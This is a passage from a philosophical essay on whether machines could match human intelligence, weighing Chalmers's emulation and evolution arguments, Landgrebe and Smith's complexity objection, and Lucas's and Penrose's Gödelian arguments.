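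Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough emulates the machine. Neither claim requires a theory of intelligence. In a 2012 reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers made this point against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who thought that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would take complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could come first, and that experiments on the emulation could later lead to understanding. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the brain's remaining structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings, but called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

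Some critics deny that a computer could match the human mind. Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not follow symbolic rules, and Roger Penrose that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer program. If brains exploit exotic physics, engineers could build devices that exploit it too, and artificial neural networks already work without explicit symbolic rules. The reply about physics preserves the claim that a machine could match the human mind, but it weakens the claim that today's narrow systems could lead to such a machine, because a device that ran on Penrose's physics would have little in common with existing AI.

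### Repeating evolution

Chalmers's other argument has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI.

Natural selection produced the human mind without planning or understanding. People can plan and understand what they are making, so they should in principle be able to produce a machine that matches it faster than evolution did. They could evolve programs artificially or use some other kind of search. The result wouldn't have to resemble a brain, so the argument holds even if brains turn out to be too intricate to copy. It does require that people can repeat whatever was essential in evolution's history, which may have included an enormous amount of luck.

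The evolution of intelligence on Earth is weak evidence about how much luck was involved. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligence arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. Suppose there are 10²² planets like the early Earth. Intelligence might evolve on one in ten of them, or on only one in 10²⁰, which would be about a hundred planets. Observers would find intelligent life on their own planet in either case, so finding it on Earth does not distinguish the two.

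One reply treats the observer's own existence as evidence. It uses the self-indication assumption, a rule by which a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. In the example, intelligence arises on 10²¹ planets if it evolves easily and on 100 if it doesn't, so the rule multiplies the odds that it evolves easily by 10¹⁹. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the rule, but odds that large are hard to trust when they were reached without any astronomical observation.

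Other species provide better evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all clever, and their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid, so the selection effect does not explain octopus intelligence. Shulman notes that luck could still have been decisive if the step from chimpanzee or octopus intelligence to human intelligence was the improbable one, or if the flatworm-like ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

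Evolution also took a very long time. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that computers would need more than a century of further progress at the pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years, to match the computing power of the whole evolution of intelligence. But AI developers do not have to repeat evolution. Language models acquired their abilities without doing so, although they learned from text written by humans, whose brains had evolved.

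Because of the doubts about luck and complexity, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation in 2012 and gave the evolution argument a secondary role. Neither doubt counts against the claim that a machine could match the human mind. An improbable outcome is still possible, and people could copy a brain no matter how lucky evolution was to produce one.

### What the mathematics adds

People often say the Church-Turing thesis shows that a computer can simulate the brain. The thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing arrived at independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. Few people dispute it, but mathematicians have proved only that several very different definitions of an algorithm describe exactly the same functions.

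The Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can work out by rote with pencil and paper. *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, although philosophers including John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland have written as if it did. For example, an imaginary machine that takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter of a minute over its third and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a program ever stops, it could write 0, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two minutes the digit would give the answer. The machine could do this for any program, which no Turing machine can. Such a machine may well be physically impossible, but Turing's mathematics doesn't rule it out.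 The thesis therefore supports the emulation argument only if the processes that matter in the brain are computable. If they are, any ordinary computer with enough time and memory can run them.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical principle to fill the gap. According to this principle, a universal computer working by "finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that anyone could experiment on. Finite means require every step to involve only a finite part of the computer, follow a finitely stated rule and take at least some minimum time. The minimum time rules out the accelerating machine. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original.

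In classical physics, a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate even a pendulum. The pendulum can start from a continuum of positions, and there are not enough finite inputs to label them all. Deutsch therefore described a universal *quantum* computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with a limited number of distinguishable states. Whether everything in nature is like this is a conjecture, and Deutsch wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists know more. The best evidence that he cited comes from the theory of black holes, which implies that the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of area A is at most

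N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG)

where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, big enough to hold a brain, this comes to about e to the power of 10⁶⁸. The number is absurdly large, but it is finite.

If Deutsch's principle is true, then for any brain there is a program that behaves exactly like it. The emulation argument needs only an approximate copy, and nobody has found a process in the brain that an ordinary computer could not approximate. But the principle provides no method for writing the program. That would require a good enough model of the brain and its starting state. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who are materialists themselves, say in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody can obtain such a model.

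The universal approximation theorem, unlike the other two, is fully proved. It concerns artificial neural networks. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks that compute

G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(yⱼ · x + θⱼ)

Here x is a list of input numbers between 0 and 1, and σ is a fixed continuous function that goes from 0 for very negative values to 1 for very positive ones. Each term in the sum is one artificial neuron. The weights yⱼ and the offset θⱼ determine which inputs switch it on, and αⱼ sets how much it then adds to the output. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f and any error margin ε > 0, some finite network has |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x. In the same year, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) extended the result, in a slightly weaker sense, to practically any function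 used in applications.

Why this works is easy to see with one input. A steep σ is almost a step, and steps added together make a staircase. A staircase of about 50 steps follows the curve x² between 0 and 1 to within about 0.01. With ten inputs, though, a grid with 50 divisions along each has about 10¹⁷ cells. Cleverer constructions can use fewer terms for some functions, but Cybenko strongly suspected that most problems would take "astronomical numbers of terms".

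So if a person's behaviour is a function from what has happened to them to what they do next, some network approximates it. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails, the cause must be poor training, too few units or the lack of a fixed relationship between input and output. This answers the objection that neural networks are the wrong kind of thing to represent intelligent behaviour, but it adds little else to the case for the match claim. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, but nobody proposes to build a mind out of polynomials. The network theorem has the same limitation as the lookup-table argument, since a suitable network could exist mathematically even if nobody could find it or run it in practice.

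### From existence to construction

The brain's existence shows that matter can be intelligent, but it does not show that engineers could arrange matter that way. Many things exist that people cannot build, such as the Sun.

However, the Sun is out of reach because of its size, whereas a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and consists of common elements. Embryos grow brains from a genome that would take up about 750 megabytes on a computer. The genome is not a full blueprint, because it works only inside a living cell and a newborn's brain still has years of learning ahead of it. Even so, materials, energy and scale are clearly not the obstacle. People may lack the knowledge to build a brain, possibly for centuries, but that would not make it impossible in principle.

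Physicalism might also be false. Chalmers takes this possibility more seriously than most advocates of AI do because he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. Many dualist views are compatible with the argument. If consciousness has no effect on what neurons do, an emulation of the neurons will behave in the same way whether or not it is conscious. Dualism defeats the argument only if something non-physical changes what people say and do in a way that no artefact could reproduce. Neurons would then sometimes fire, or fail to fire, in ways that the laws of physics do not allow. Nobody has observed this, but nobody has measured a living brain precisely enough to rule it out. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

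Even the existence of souls would not quite refute the claim that a machine could match the human mind. Turing answered the theological objection by saying that building thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

Another objection is that a simulation is not the thing simulated. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and Searle argued that a simulated brain need not have a mind. But a simulated calculator gives correct sums, and if a simulated mathematician found a proof, it would be a real proof. Chalmers avoids the objection by defining intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a good enough simulation of an intelligent person counts as intelligent. If intelligence requires understanding or consciousness, the emulation argument needs the further premise that copying the brain's internal organisation reproduces them too. Chalmers accepts that premise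 and Searle rejects it.

### How much computation a brain performs

Published estimates of the brain's computation differ enormously, mainly because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with about a billion operations a second. He multiplied by 100,000 to scale up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy includes an estimate based on the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to handle each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

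Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation shows how the computing power needed grows with the level of detail. The right-hand column below gives the time a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of a leading supercomputer, would take to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10 microseconds |
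| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 0.1 seconds |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | about 3 hours |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | about 4 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | about 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

The highest figure is 10³⁰ times the lowest. At the low end, a single AI chip could match a brain's computation, while at the high end all the computers on Earth together could not. None of the figures includes the computation needed to find the right program.

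The spread has little bearing on whether a machine could match the brain in principle, because a slow emulation would eventually give the same answers as a fast one. Even at 10⁴³ operations a second, an 80-year life comes to fewer than 10⁵³ operations, far short of a computation with 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) steps. Intelligence itself may not need that much computation. The brain runs on 20 watts, and most of the computation at the high end would go into imitating its chemistry on hardware that works quite differently.

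## The objection that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Copying a brain in software requires a model of the brain, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever have a good enough one. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. In October 2026, they restated the book's argument, claiming that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They are materialists, so their argument doesn't appeal to souls. If they are right, no machine will match or exceed human intelligence.

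### The argument

Their argument has four premises:

1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. A computer could have human-level intelligence only by running an adequate model of whatever produces that intelligence.
3. The human organism, in its natural and social surroundings, produces it, and this is a complex system.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system.

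It follows that no computer will have human-level intelligence. A faster computer would make no difference, because there would be no model to run on it.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. Most machines are logic systems. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. The parts of a complex system change over time, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it at once. Energy from outside keeps it from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic. The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith also count every organism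 as one.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's definition of "adequate", which allows a model to be approximate as long as its errors don't affect the purpose it serves. A weather model that is adequate for tomorrow's forecast can be useless for next month's. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that computers can at best emulate the mind partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. They put language models in this category because these models get syntax mostly right.

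### Ergodicity and the wealth gamble

A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time in one case equals its average over many cases. Someone who rolls a die all day will average about 3.5, and so will a large crowd who roll once each. Adult height is not ergodic, because measuring one woman every year for decades reveals very little about the average height of women.

Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. In the gamble that Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, describes, a player tosses a coin each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

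½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a typical player gets about as many tails as heads. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and the luckiest one in every 60,000 players hold more than half of all the money.

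The gamble is non-ergodic, but one rule describes it completely: each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Anyone can use that rule to calculate the chance of every outcome after any number of rounds. The rule is also easy to learn from data. Someone who recorded one player's wealth for a few hundred rounds and divided each amount by the one before would get only 1.5 and 0.6, about equally often. Peters points out that although wealth is not ergodic, its growth rate is. The logarithm of wealth changes by about −0.05 a round on average, whether one follows a single player for a long time or many players for one round. Peters responds to non-ergodicity by looking for an ergodic quantity, and does not conclude that modelling is hopeless.

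Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they think lack such regularity. They may be right, but then the lack of regularity is what makes a system impossible to model, rather than non-ergodicity. They would need to show that nothing in human thought stays stable in the way the growth rate does in the gamble, and grammar, habits and arithmetic all seem to.

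### From the gamble to training data

Machine learning selects the model with the lowest average error on a set of training examples. That average predicts later performance well if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always come from a different distribution. A low training error then "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour that human intelligence generates.

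But a non-ergodic process can have a future just like its past. For example, suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Each coin always lands the same way, while half of all the coins land heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Next year's coins will be like this year's. A program trained on a thousand of these coins could watch one toss of a new coin and predict every later toss of that coin.

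The future often differs from the past, which removes the guarantee that a learner will succeed, but it may still succeed, as people regularly do. Doctors who trained before 2020 had never seen a case of COVID-19. They treated it using what they knew about lungs, viruses and blood oxygen, made some mistakes, and learned from them. They could do this because most of what they had learned was still true. Experience helps people only when the future has something in common with the past, and a machine may be able to learn that part too.

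Landgrebe and Smith think that a brain, unlike an algorithm, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence. Their example is a foraging parrot that solves a new kind of problem at the first attempt. But evolution and a lifetime of foraging have prepared the parrot, even if it has never met that particular problem. Landgrebe and Smith also admit that nobody understands how the parrot does it, so nobody knows that an algorithm couldn't do something similar.

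Simon argues that people don't cope with complex systems as well as someone with adequate models of them would. For example, nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If muddling through like this counts as coping, then coping doesn't require adequate models, and a computer could do it too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon was attacking had a flaw, but said the argument was Simon's and not theirs. Their 2026 paper still relies on the claim that brains can handle novelty and machines can't.

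The paper also predicts that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, announced the following month, was not in any training material. Its ingredients may have been, but human mathematicians also work with ingredients they learned from others.

Conversation is a further test, because the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the book's claim that it is "impossible to even begin to collect" the data for training a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport, a computer scientist and a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, replies that people can converse and asks why a machine couldn't. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an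 argument that some current systems perform at "Turing-test level" or better. Landgrebe and Smith distrust much of the evidence for AI's abilities, especially benchmark scores, and could reply that a language model is only a partial model of language. But if a partial model is enough to hold a conversation, it might also be enough for much else that people do.

### Simulating a brain particle by particle

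According to Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so the principle seems to contradict Landgrebe and Smith. They have three answers.

They first point out that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that nobody has proved the principle, but the case for emulation needs only an approximate copy of the brain. Gaps in physics mean that a process no computer can approximate might exist, but they are not evidence that it does.

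Their best answer is that a simulation needs equations and a starting point. To simulate a brain by Deutsch's method, someone would need its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy, which determines how it changes. They would also need the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all this, because quantum mechanics does not let anyone measure the complete state of a single system. Even storing one byte per particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives.

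This is a convincing objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but intelligence can't depend on the exact state of every particle. Heat constantly jostles the brain's molecules, its cells keep replacing their proteins, and coffee alters its chemistry, yet people can still do long division. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and cite intoxication and neurological disease as evidence that even partial faults do harm. These examples show that some details matter, but the example of coffee shows that others matter little or not at all. Nobody yet knows how much detail a simulation would need, but it must be far less than the state of 10²⁶ particles.

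Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would follow one path of a non-ergodic system, and forecasting would be as hard as before. But the original brain can't predict its environment either. If it can still deal with new situations, an exact simulation given the same inputs would deal with them equally well. A simulated doctor who diagnosed patients as well as the real one would match human intelligence without being any better at forecasting.

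Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a complex system's behaviour might be computable once somebody knows its equations and starting state. They write that "in-principle simulability is compatible with" their thesis, which is that people cannot obtain the relevant models in practice. Their thesis therefore does not contradict the claim that a machine could in principle match the human mind. When they say that machines will "never" have general intelligence, they are predicting what people will be able to find out.

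### Building a mind without copying one

Even if nobody will ever model a particular person's brain, it does not follow that nobody can build a different system that is just as intelligent.

The book says that even an approximate model of a complex system is "predestined to fail" because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This describes well what chaos does to forecasts. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the quantity itself in ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only another ten days. Rapaport seems to misread the passage when he suggests that it is about NP problems. NP is about how hard a problem is to compute, whereas chaos magnifies errors even when each step is easy to compute.

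However, a model can simulate something realistically without forecasting it accurately. Simon observes that nobody can predict to the minute when a hurricane will make landfall, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an AGI would only have to be an example of human-level intelligence. Digital immortality, in which a computer carries on as a particular person, might require more accuracy, so Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a stronger objection to it.

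In the 2024 paper, Simon makes the same point with the SP-1200, a drum machine from the 1980s. It forced beats onto a coarse grid, so it couldn't reproduce the subtle timing of human drummers, but the Wu-Tang Clan still made music with it. Similarly, a machine whose thinking differed from ours in many small ways could still be intelligent. To show otherwise, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify a difference that prevents it from being intelligent.

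Landgrebe and Smith might reply that complexity itself is the difference. They argue in their book that a model made of computable functions can only be a model of a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. Simon also questions their claim that computers can't be complex systems. In the Game of Life, a program invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rules fit into two sentences, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Training a neural network is also non-ergodic, because the network's final state can depend on its starting state. Landgrebe and Smith answered that a program can produce output like that of a complex system without being a complex system. But if a machine's output were as good as a person's across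 nearly all cognitive tasks, it would be an AGI whether or not it counted as a complex system.

### Two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport argues that the book moves between two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no *currently known* mathematical methods can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no such methods *can* exist. The book officially makes the stronger claim, that AGI is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and illustrates this with the halting problem.

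But mathematicians have proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can always tell whether any given program will stop. If such a program existed, someone could write another that uses it to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way. The book contains no comparable proof about complex systems. It surveys existing methods and explains why each one falls short, which supports only the weaker claim.

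The book considers whether mathematicians might discover better methods, but says that this would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus and that leading figures have ruled it out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists may be wrong about the future of mathematics.

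The argument may also be circular. In one passage of the book, Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is the definition, calling the brain a complex system assumes what they need to prove. If complex systems are instead defined by the seven features, Landgrebe and Smith need a separate argument that no system with those features can be adequately modelled.

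Landgrebe and Smith compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine, which would break known physical laws such as the conservation of energy. They also appeal to thermodynamics in their case against AGI. The laws of thermodynamics, which the brain also obeys, restrict what happens to energy and entropy, but nobody has derived from them a limit on how intelligently a program can behave.

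Rapaport's other main criticism is that the book demands perfection. It says that people need self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable. They also vary in ability, as people do at everything else, and an AGI would only have to come within the human range. On this view, imperfect models may even be necessary for intelligence, because a mind that tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

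Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that human mathematics can describe only regularities, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence *at any level of exactness*. Their complaint is fair, since the book's definition of "adequate" explicitly allows approximation. But this makes their conclusion harder to prove, because they must now show that no approximation, whether people write it or a training process finds it, will ever be good enough for human-level performance. People already use approximations for problems they cannot solve exactly. There is no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies under gravity, but NASA's DART spacecraft still hit an asteroid about 160 metres wide, seven million miles from Earth, and changed its course.

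Rapaport (2023), in a draft also called *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough. Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to doubt that anyone will write down the equations of a human brain, but most AI developers aren't trying to. AlphaZero, for example, plays Go better than any human without containing a model of a Go player's brain.

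## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and uncomputability

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose based their case on a theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They argued that for any given computer there is a truth that it cannot prove but a human can see, so no computer can do everything a human mind does.

### Three theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can check whether any supposed proof follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, is that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness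 Theorems*, very little arithmetic is enough, but it has to include both addition and multiplication. Arithmetic with addition alone is complete, and so is Euclidean geometry.

Gödel's undecided statement amounts to "This sentence is not provable in the system". If the system proved the sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict the sentence. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence. That is what the sentence states, so it is true.

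Gödel could make a sentence of arithmetic refer to itself because he gave every formula a number, which turned statements about formulas into statements about numbers. A similar trick works in English. To "fill" a phrase here means to put the phrase, in quotation marks, into its own blank. Filling "___ is short" gives "'___ is short' is short". Filling "the result of filling ___ is not provable" gives "the result of filling 'the result of filling ___ is not provable' is not provable", which is a sentence about itself.

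Anyone can add the undecided sentence as a new axiom, so the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in every system. The enlarged system, however, has a new undecided sentence. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The halting problem has no general solution for a similar reason. Suppose someone numbers all the programs that take a whole number as input, and the list begins like this:

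| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: double the input | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| Program 2: square the input | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| Program 3: always answer 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal gives 3, 5 and 8. A function f with these values differs from program 1 at input 1, from program 2 at input 2, and so on. Some programs never stop, so let f(n) be 0 whenever program n runs forever on input n. If an algorithm could solve the halting problem, a programmer could use it to write a program for f. That program would have some number m on the list. Its answer to input m would be f(m), but f(m) is defined as 1 more than that answer. This is a contradiction, so no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

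This result implies a form of Gödel's theorem. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and could prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program never stops on this input". A computer could then solve the halting problem by generating the system's proofs until it found a proof or disproof of the relevant statement. Since no computer can solve the halting problem, for any formal system that proves only truths, some program runs forever although the system cannot prove that it does. Penrose calls statements that a particular computation never stops "P-sentences", and his argument is mainly about them.

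Rice's theorem, which Majumdar used, extends this result to every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what output a program gives for each input. Squaring the input is one such property. Given any program p and input n, we can write a new program that runs p on n, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input only if p stops on n, so a perfect test for squaring would solve the halting problem.

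### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so some formal system proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true.
2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
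4. The human can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so the human's mind is not this machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes.

Lucas concluded that human minds are not machines. Engineers could add the Gödel sentence that a machine cannot prove to its axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even if they added a rule that keeps supplying Gödel sentences forever, the enlarged system would still have a finite description, and so a Gödel sentence of its own.

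Turing had already replied to this kind of objection in 1950. He said that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines, because another might know the answer. Lucas answered that the question is whether any single machine is the same as a mind, not which is superior. This answers Turing's point about other machines, but it does not show that humans are free of the limitation.

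### What the human would have to know

The weak step is the claim that a human can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional itself, as Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). To do better than the machine, the human has to know that the system is consistent.

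People can sometimes know that a formal system is consistent. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic using assumptions from outside it. But the system in Lucas's argument is supposed to capture everything the human can prove, including proofs like Gentzen's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that it isn't clear how people could step outside themselves to check their own consistency.

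Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans are inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people drop a contradiction when they notice it. But people can hold inconsistent beliefs for a long time without noticing. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent, and the mathematicians who had relied on it did not assert that 2 + 2 = 5. A machine could also have a hidden contradiction, or use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

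Lucas also argued that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. Perhaps they must, but that doesn't make the assumption true. A machine could assume its own consistency too, without coming any closer to proving it.

To see that a system's Gödel sentence is true, a human has to know which system it is and that it is consistent. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the formal system behind a human mind might be too complex for anyone to understand. Writing down the Gödel sentence is a mechanical task given a full description of the system, but seeing that the sentence is true is difficult. A mathematician given the Gödel sentence of an emulation of her own brain would have billions of symbols and no idea whether the system behind them was consistent.

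Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might, but the comparison with a machine would then be unfair. Chalmers observes that someone who learns about her own system from brain scans is using outside information, and that a machine with the same information could also come to know that its system was consistent. The argument needs her to identify the system by her own reasoning alone, but introspection does not reveal which algorithm a brain runs, if it runs one.

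Humans may have the same kind of blind spot as machines. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. A pocket calculator could display the sentence, but that would not show that it has a better mind than Lucas. Lucas thought that conscious beings, unlike machines, can reflect on themselves without needing an extra part. Even if he is right, he still cannot consistently assert Whiteley's sentence.

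Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines but did not think he had proved it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out assumptions about truth and provability that seem to include everything Lucas needs. Gödel's either-or statement follows from these assumptions, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the claim that the mind is not a machine cannot be derived from them.

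### Penrose's versions

Penrose defended the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second, he concludes that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find mathematical truth. An algorithm is sound if everything it proves is true. Chalmers accepts this conclusion but thinks it does not count against AI, because people could be running a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

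Penrose (1996) grants that such an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. He argues that natural selection could not have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, because advanced mathematics did nothing for our remote ancestors. Selection could only have favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. But a general ability to learn and reason would also have helped our ancestors, and the argument from selection does not show that such an ability cannot be computational.

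Penrose also argues that engineers who built a robot mathematician would know the procedures they had used, and could work out from them the formal system that the robot embodied. Perhaps they could, but knowing how they trained the robot would not tell them that all its firmest mathematical beliefs were true, just as knowing how children learn arithmetic does not tell a teacher that a child's answers are right.

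*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to examine a system and see that it is sound. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", must then be sound too.
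3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just shown that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F. F′ contains both, so F′ can prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is the mathematician's certainty that her own reasoning is sound, and shows that this certainty can produce a contradiction even if her mind is not a machine. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would know that she did, and her beliefs would contradict each other. She is certain that they don't, so she concludes that she does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. The reasoning assumes that she knows what she believes and can draw simple inferences, but not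 that she is a computer, so the contradiction gives her no reason to deny that she is one.

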